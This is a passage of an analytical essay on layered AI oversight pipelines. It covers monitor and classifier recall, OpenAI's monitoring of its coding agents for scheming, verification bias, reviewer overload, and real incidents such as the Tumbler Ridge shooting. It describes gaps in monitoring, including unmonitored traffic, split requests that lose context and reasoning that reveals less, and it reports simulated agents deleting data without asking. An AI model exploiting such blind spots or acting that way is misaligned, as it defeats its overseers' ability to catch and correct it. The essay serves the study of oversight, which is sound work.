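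Even if the catch rate for single answers were correct, the chance of stopping an attacker would also depend on how many answers the attacker needed and whether the safeguard's misses were independent. OpenAI expects that anyone trying to make a weapon would need the model's help repeatedly, over weeks or months. If the safeguard caught 80% of dangerous answers and its misses were independent, five such answers would all get through about 0.03% of the time. If its misses depended on something all five answers had in common, all five might get through almost as often as one.

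The tiers divide the work sensibly. The topic classifier only has to recognise biology, not danger, and OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. This is close to Viola and Jones's principle that an early stage should pass almost every real case to the next stage. As a result, the reasoning monitor must read a great deal of harmless biology.

### What later system cards add

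OpenAI used the same two monitors for GPT-5 and reprinted the same figures without retesting the monitors. But a monitor's recall depends on the text it checks, and that text now came from a different model.

OpenAI checked its monitoring of answers against new attacks. Testers on a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 jailbreak reports, which fell into six groups. OpenAI reviewed ten examples from each group and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. OpenAI attributes the other two to errors in its grading rubrics.

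Fifty-eight successes out of 58 would rule out a miss rate above about 5% if the tests were independent, but variations on one technique are not independent. If each group of variations counts as a single test, six successes out of six are compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%. And if OpenAI ran only the reasoning monitor on these answers, the result doesn't show whether the topic classifier would have escalated them.

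In April 2026, OpenAI described the results of GPT-5.5's biology tests in words. Expert testers could make the model itself fail, but the final safeguards blocked every high-severity jailbreak that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified. This result measures recall on attacks the company already knew about, and any thorough repair should bring that recall to 100%.

OpenAI's September 2026 pipeline for GPT-6 Astra covers cyberattacks as well as biological and chemical weapons. Its first tier combines several topic classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, and OpenAI escalates content if any of them flags it. This tier therefore works like a blocking stack inside a cascade.

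OpenAI also evaluated this hierarchy end to end, so there is no need to multiply figures from different tests. The test cases came from real traffic, OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples of behaviour the company had not yet observed. The choice of cases still limits the result, because a real conversation can enter such a set only after a person or program has noticed it, and the synthetic examples cover only what OpenAI thought of.

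The company published some block rates for its combined safeguards when it launched dots, a product in which Astra works continuously on a user's behalf. On tests of high-risk cyber activity, the safeguards blocked 87.5% of cases in dots and 85% in the existing set-up. These rates are closer to end-to-end recall than a single tier's rate would be, but they do not show which stage failed to block the remaining cases.

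Figures from Anthropic and Google have similar limits. Anthropic's trial on real traffic measured how often the probe escalated and how often the system refused, but the miss rates came from recorded attacks. Google's error rates for the Gemini cascade came from test sets. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for Claude Code comes from real actions, but only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

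### Monitoring OpenAI's own coding agents

OpenAI also monitors its employees' coding agents, in this case for misbehaviour by the model rather than the user. In March 2026 it announced that this monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most powerful models. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and the system sent the more severe cases to people for review within 30 minutes. Because a strong model read every monitored run, the important handoff was from that model to the reviewers.

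IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported that in the first five months OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. No real conversation had triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate alerts, many of them during OpenAI's own red-teaming.

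That is roughly seven alerts a day, or fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories. Reviewers with a queue this short could probably handle a lower threshold. We can't tell from the count alone whether they need one, because alerts would be rare whether the agents seldom misbehaved or the monitor missed most of their misbehavior.

Employees' own reports provide some independent evidence. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, as well as incidents that nobody had reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. Ten flagged out of ten would be compatible with a recall as low as 74%, and 100 out of 100 with a recall as low as 97%. Employees also tend to notice obvious trouble, such as a missing file, which a monitor probably detects most easily too. Both might miss an agent that quietly did poor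 work.

The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1% of the total, came mainly from custom or local set-ups. Up to 10,000 in every ten million trajectories would reach no stage of the pipeline. These trajectories are not a random sample, so they could account for well over 0.1% of the misbehaviour.

### Extending the monitoring to Astra

OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company, including during training and evaluation, and the monitoring system can page people who can stop the work. A similar system covers most customers. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works and can pause or end a conversation, although a harmful action may be complete by then.

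Coverage depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI does not apply the system to one older interface, Chat Completions, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Some requests through a newer interface carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor checks each of these requests and can raise an alert, but it cannot join them into one record or automatically pause the conversation. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups in one request and the original files in the next. If the monitor passes each deletion as routine but would have flagged the two together, the miss is a handoff failure caused by lost context.

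A detailed explanation of why a conversation stopped is also not always available, because of OpenAI's privacy commitments, which include a promise to some customers to retain no data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, may have to review a paused action before the agent continues, while tasks run through the programming interface simply stop. The company expects false alarms, including on long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

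The most detailed alert figures for Astra come from a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both Astra and its predecessor produce a new ending with simulated tools. OpenAI's monitor then graded the severity of each ending from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Severity 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

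| Flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% (about 10,550) | 13.62% (about 7,380) |
| Severity 3 | 73 | 34 |
| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 |

The difference in severity 3 flags is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it may partly reflect how well the monitor could detect each model's misbehaviour. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. If the two models had behaved equally badly, the monitor would have had to catch Astra's severe actions less than half as often as its predecessor's to produce this difference. Astra therefore probably did behave better, though it is uncertain by how much.

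The lower grades matter for the handoff to human reviewers. If reviewers received only flags of severity 3 and above, they would read 34 of Astra's cases and none of the other 7,380. If even 1% of those others were severe cases that the monitor had graded too low, about 74 severe cases would go unread even though the monitor had flagged them, more than twice as many cases as the reviewers received.

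### Verification bias

Medical researchers call the problem of unseen misses *verification bias*. Patients usually get a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only if they test positive on a screening test. A study that counts only patients with a definitive result will therefore find very few false negatives and overstate the screening test's recall. An escalation cascade produces the same bias automatically, because people normally label only what the first stage flags.

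Suppose the first stage escalates 50,000 of a million exchanges, and labelling shows that 95 of them are harmful. The developer then knows the stage's precision, which is 95 out of 50,000, or 0.19%. To calculate its recall, the developer also needs to know how many of the 950,000 exchanges it cleared are harmful. If the developer counts only labelled exchanges, recall will appear to be 100%, because the stage escalated all 95 of the harmful exchanges in that set.

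Reviewers can check for missed items by reading a random sample of the cleared exchanges. Suppose they read 10,000 and find nothing harmful. If a share *r* of the cleared exchanges is harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample is about *e* to the power −10,000*r*. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.03%, so the sample rules out only higher values of *r* at the 95% confidence level. A share of 0.03% would mean 285 missed items among the 950,000 cleared exchanges. The first stage may therefore have caught as few as 95 of 380 harmful exchanges, a recall of 25%.

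| Cleared exchanges read, none harmful | Misses still possible | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2,850 | 3% |
| 10,000 | about 285 | 25% |
| 30,000 | about 95 | 50% |
| 230,000 | about 11 | 90% |

At a minute per exchange, reading the sample in the last row would take one person about two years of full-time work. Even if the stage had missed only five exchanges, a sample of 230,000 would include at least one of them about three times in four, and the developer would then have to read more exchanges to establish the same minimum.

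These figures also depend on the reviewers making no mistakes. Each exchange in a sample of 10,000 represents 95 exchanges in the cleared traffic, so one harmless exchange wrongly labelled as harmful adds 95 to the estimated number of misses.

### Estimating the unseen misses

The standard statistical correction for verification bias dates from a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. It uses the harmful share among the labelled negatives to estimate the number among all the negatives. If *h* is the share of labelled cleared exchanges that are harmful, the corrected estimate in this example is

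recall = 95 / (95 + 950,000 × *h*)

If one exchange in the sample of 10,000 turns out to be harmful, the developer would estimate 95 misses and a recall of 50%. Without the correction, the developer would count 95 catches and one miss and report a recall of 99%. The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain, because finding one harmful exchange is consistent with about 2 to 530 misses, or a recall of 15% to 98%.

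The method assumes that, among exchanges with the same result from the first stage, harmful ones are no more likely to be labelled than harmless ones. User reports break this assumption because people report harm. A developer who mixed them into the random sample would overestimate the misses, so the two need separate counts. If nobody labels any cleared exchanges, the developer has no value of *h* to put into the formula.

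**Sampling near the threshold** makes better use of the same reading time. Suppose 20,000 of the cleared exchanges scored just below the threshold, and reviewers read 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the remaining 930,000. Each exchange read from the first group represents four, so finding two harmful ones suggests eight misses in that group. This is a good way to learn whether a slightly lower threshold would help.

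This method is bad at finding confident misses. Each sampled exchange from the larger group now represents 186 exchanges, so there could be up to 558 misses even if a sample of 5,000 contains none. Even if the estimate of eight is right, recall could be as low as 14%, compared with 25% for the simple random sample. In the GuardChain experiment, well over half of the unfamiliar attacks were confident misses, which this method samples least.

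**Planted test cases** avoid the problem of rarity because the developer knows in advance which items are harmful. OpenAI used them to test Auto-review, a model that checks certain commands before an agent may run them outside a restricted environment. It had Astra edit records of its employees' use of dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the user's permission, and tested 30 cases in each of six categories. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to measure how often Auto-review denied real work.

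The reviewer generally did well, but slightly less well where the user's authorisation was ambiguous. Thirty cases support only a rough estimate, though. A reviewer that caught 27 of them could have a true recall anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Testing one reviewer directly also doesn't show whether the pipeline would have sent it the case. To test the handoffs, a developer must insert the cases at the start of the pipeline and make sure that nobody suspends a real account because of them.

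The main weakness of planted cases is that they may not resemble the harm that gets through. For the rarest harms, they may be the only option. OpenAI's severity 4 has appeared only as a false alarm or in synthetic tests, so the company has no real examples for measuring recall. Planted cases can still reveal serious gaps, as they did when the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of the deliberately wrong answers described in the previous section.

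**Running the last automated stage on everything** applies the later-stage test to live traffic. In the example, it would mean 950,000 extra runs, 19 times as many as for an ordinary batch of escalated traffic. If that stage has 90% recall and flags 1% of harmless exchanges, people would have about 9,500 flagged exchanges to read, slightly fewer than the 10,000 in the random sample. If the first stage had missed five harmful exchanges, the full run would be expected to find four or five, whereas the random sample would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding any.

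A developer can spread the work out by continuously sending a random 1% of cleared exchanges to the later stage. This adds 9,500 runs to the usual 50,000, a 19% increase, and about 95 flags for people to read. It would take 100 such batches to check as many exchanges as one full run, which may be too slow if a new kind of misuse is spreading.

Running the second stage on every input reveals handoff failures but not the misses that both stages share. In Yang's experiment, Claude Opus caught only about half of the harmful actions that Claude Haiku missed. Running Opus on every action would therefore have produced an estimate of 94% for Haiku's recall, when the actual figure was 89%.

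## When the next stage is a person

The last handoff in most oversight pipelines goes to a person. A developer can double the number of exchanges a classifier processes by buying more computation, but a review team can read only so many cases a day, and when harm is rare, most of those cases are false alarms. A case may also wait overnight while the user or agent carries on. Unlike a classifier, which only has to return a label, a reviewer has to decide what to do about the case, often without a clear rule on whether to close an account, contact a family or call the police.

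### Alert load and accuracy

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In an experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. The earlier calculation for a million exchanges was based on perfect reviewers, so real ones would probably find fewer harmful exchanges, especially when a low first-stage threshold fills their queue with false alarms. Reading a conversation differs from scanning an image, though, so the size of the effect on reviewers is a guess.

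People also respond less to alerts when they are frequent. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) examines the reminders that a records system showed to primary-care clinicians. The clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The study was observational, so the explanation may instead be that visits with many reminders were the most complicated ones.

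People who supervise AI agents face a similar load. Anthropic reported in its account of Claude Code's auto mode that users approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly as many as one who approves everything unread. The two would differ only on the few requests they should refuse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in, which means many actions now run without a human decision.

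How much people have to read also depends on how well the automated stage's confidence indicates whether it is right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 16 AI agents that audited hospital records. In a typical case, an agent had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and an oversight rule sent some verdicts to a clinician.

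Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Over 10,000 audits, that is 3,920 reviews for GPT-5.4 and 2,960 for Sonnet 5. A hospital whose clinicians could manage 3,000 reviews would have to choose Sonnet 5, even though GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher on a benchmark.

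Both shares are surprisingly large. If clinicians never made mistakes, sending them a random 12% or 13% of cases would raise average accuracy to 76%. The extra reviews are presumably due to clinicians' errors, the margin the statistical test requires, or confidence scores that are too coarse to select a smaller share. Chatrath and colleagues tested each rule on cases they had not used to choose it.

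### Sending cases to a busy reviewer

Some deferral rules treat a human review as a purchase at a fixed price. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, designed a cascade in which a small language model answers first and a larger one takes over when the small one's confidence is low. A human expert receives the cases about which the models remain too uncertain. The thresholds are set to minimise

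P(error without human review) + λ₁ × computing cost + λ₂ × P(human review)

If computation is ignored, the best policy under this formula is to pass a case on whenever its chance of error exceeds λ₂, which is Chow's rule with an expert as the final stage.

The formula doesn't include the number of cases already waiting. Suppose λ₂ is 0.2 and 1,000 of the day's cases have a chance of error above 20%, but the experts can read only 300. The rule still sends all 1,000, and 700 of them go unread. A developer with a fixed review team would do better to raise λ₂ until only 300 cases qualify, and to decide beforehand what happens to the rest.

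Fanconi and van der Schaar also assume that the expert always gives the right answer. When the reviewer can be wrong, the rule Jitkrittum and colleagues derived for two models applies to people as well. If the model is 90% likely to be right about a case and a tired reviewer is 85% likely, escalating the case makes a right answer less likely.

The assumption matters more because the cascade keeps adjusting its thresholds to the experts' answers. It gets those answers only for cases it passes on, so verification bias also affects its training data, and the thresholds cannot adapt to confident misses.

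### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home and then five students and a teacher at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They found that the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and banned the account, but they did not refer it to the police because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

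The flag reached a person, who acted on it. The ban settled whether OpenAI should keep serving this user, but it did nothing about the danger to anyone else, and the company could no longer see the conversation. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because an attack eight months away may not be imminent on the day of the review, and nobody looks at a closed case again unless something reopens it.

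The plaintiffs suing OpenAI give a different account. Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, and 30 more people who were at the school sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, as Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*. The September plaintiffs also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role. His statement, as quoted by Bond, does not address whether investigators recommended a referral. The Wall Street Journal has reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police.

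The two versions need different fixes. If reviewers applied a threshold that was too strict, OpenAI can lower it. If they recommended a referral and managers rejected it, a lower threshold would not help, because the reviewers had already judged that the case met the existing one. The company would instead need a rule about who may overturn such a recommendation, and a record of the reasons whenever someone does.

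Neither version establishes a handoff failure in the strict sense, because the later stage here is the police. Nobody knows how officers would have responded in June 2025 to a report about a teenager's conversations, or whether their response would have prevented an attack the following February.

### The second account

After the ban, the shooter opened another ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O’Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's automated systems ever flagged it. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Mark Follman, a magazine journalist who read large parts of both accounts, asked the company this and got no answer.

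The answer would determine what kind of failure this was. The detectors failed if no system flagged the second account, and the handoff failed if a system flagged it but nobody read the flag. If a reviewer read the flag and dismissed it without knowing about the earlier ban, the problem was the missing history. OpenAI's statement that it was unaware of the account is compatible with the first two cases but not the third, since software can record a flag that no person sees.

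### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for the failure to alert the police. By then the company had loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before reviewers can find a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

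According to her letter, OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before 26 February. The letter does not give the date the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, reviewing accounts already banned for violence again might have led to a referral in time. When a developer lowers a threshold, the cases that narrowly missed the old one are an obvious place to start, and rereading them takes far less effort than sampling ordinary traffic.

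OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current sequence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. The reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. A real threat therefore has to pass one automated stage and two human decisions to reach the police. If each of these three steps passed on 80% of the real threats it received, the police would learn of about half of them.

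Between July and September 2026, law enforcement agencies received over 200 referrals from OpenAI. As Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company did not say how many led to arrests, how the number compared with earlier quarters or how many conversations it had considered. It will publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including particular figures. The most useful data for judging the referral threshold would be on cases that investigators examined but did not refer, including anything later learned about those users.

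A case can lose context when it is referred. In one example, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they had to interpret half a conversation. Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers had the same weakness. A referral can also seriously harm someone who has not committed a crime.

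### Who has a duty to report

OpenAI makes far more reports where its legal duty is clearer. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, some 300 times the number of violence referrals. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the law, because the two kinds of harm are not equally common, and because software can recognise many known images automatically, while assessing a threat of violence requires a judgement about what someone intends to do.

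Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, wants a similar duty to report threats. He told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, is more sceptical. In NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), he argues that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

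Simple arithmetic supports some of Goldman's caution. Suppose investigators examine 5,000 alarming accounts in a quarter, and five belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule might refer 200 accounts to the police, including two of the five, while a looser one might refer 2,000, including four. The looser rule finds two more attackers, but it gives the police ten times as many people to assess, 1,996 of whom would not attack anyone. Whether the looser rule is worthwhile depends on what the police can do with a weak lead, so OpenAI cannot set the threshold sensibly by looking only at its own stage.

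Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would instead require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation as soon as a user expressed an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously injure someone else. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge.

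The availability requirement closes one deferral gap, because a chatbot could not meet its duty by pointing to an unstaffed line. But the handoff still depends on the user accepting it, which someone in despair may do, but someone planning an attack has good reason to end the chat instead. The bill does not create a general duty to report such a person to the police. DLA Piper explains that it instead requires companies to publish their policies and statistics. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, found it unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one.

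### The Raine lawsuit

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a person read the flag. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that nobody acted on the flags in their son's case. In a lawsuit filed that August, they say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone in response.

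OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In a November 2025 court response, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. That response concerns what the model said to him, while the parents' allegation about the flags concerns a separate stage, whose scores could have gone to someone other than the user.

If the figures in the complaint are right, the detector worked, but no person or program was responsible for responding to its output. This problem is more basic than a badly placed threshold, because even a score of 0.99 achieves nothing without a response. It is also more basic than the ambiguous "review" verdict in Yang's experiment, which at least indicates that a person is needed.

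OpenAI introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's may receive a notice when the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notice gives only the information needed to support the child's safety, and parents cannot read the conversations. The score can now lead to a parent being alerted, but only in families that have linked their accounts, and human review still delays the notice.

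### What incidents can and cannot establish

Both cases show that a correct flag may not lead to effective action. They cannot show how often this happens, because such cases become public very selectively. A flag leaves a score, a review leaves a decision and perhaps some emails, and lawyers can later demand all of these. When every stage misses a harmful conversation, there may be no record that anyone would think to look for. The second Tumbler Ridge account came to light only because the police named its owner. A count of published incidents would therefore exaggerate the share of failures that occur at handoffs.

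Hindsight also makes it hard to judge the reviewers fairly. One banned account is now known to have belonged to a killer, but in June 2025 the reviewers had to pick it out from other accounts with violent content, most of which probably belonged to people who never hurt anyone. A fair test would require mixing that account with similar ones and asking experts who don't know the outcome which they would refer.

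### Structured handovers in hospitals

Medical researchers have gone beyond case reports and measured what happens when people change how they hand over. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied trainee doctors on children's wards at nine North American hospitals. The doctors learned to pass on every patient at the end of a shift in a fixed order known as I-PASS. Each of its five parts has a plausible counterpart in AI review:

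| Part of I-PASS | On the ward | In AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How urgent the case is, and on what scale |
| Patient summary | History and treatment so far | Both sides of the exchange, with earlier flags and bans |
| Action list | Tasks, with times and owners | The decision needed, its owner and its deadline |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | What to do if the user returns or nobody responds |
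| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points | The reviewer restates the concern before closing the case |

Starmer and colleagues compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Injuries caused by errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The spoken handover took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so the improvement did not come from longer conversations.

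The main weakness is that no hospitals carried on as before for comparison. Errors might have fallen anyway as the hospitals made other improvements. Injuries that the doctors could not have prevented stayed at about three per 100 admissions, which makes it less likely that the later patients were easier to treat. But the reduction in errors was statistically clear at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also combined the fixed order with training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell how much the order contributed.

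For AI review, the patient summary and the contingency plan look most useful. If OpenAI had linked the two Tumbler Ridge accounts, a summary would have shown a reviewer of the second account that the company had banned the same person before. A contingency plan sets what happens by default when nobody responds to a flag. Having the reviewer restate the concern is harder to adopt, because it takes time on every case and most cases in an AI queue are false alarms. A developer might reserve it for the few cases that reach an in-depth investigation.

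I-PASS cannot fix a threshold gap. A doctor going off shift hands over every patient on the ward, but a cascade passes on only some cases, and a better summary does not help with the rest. For the cases that do reach reviewers, a developer could run a stronger test than the hospitals did. It could randomly assign flagged cases to arrive with either a bare label or a structured summary, and include planted cases in both groups. The differences in reviewers' accuracy and reading time would show the summary's effect.
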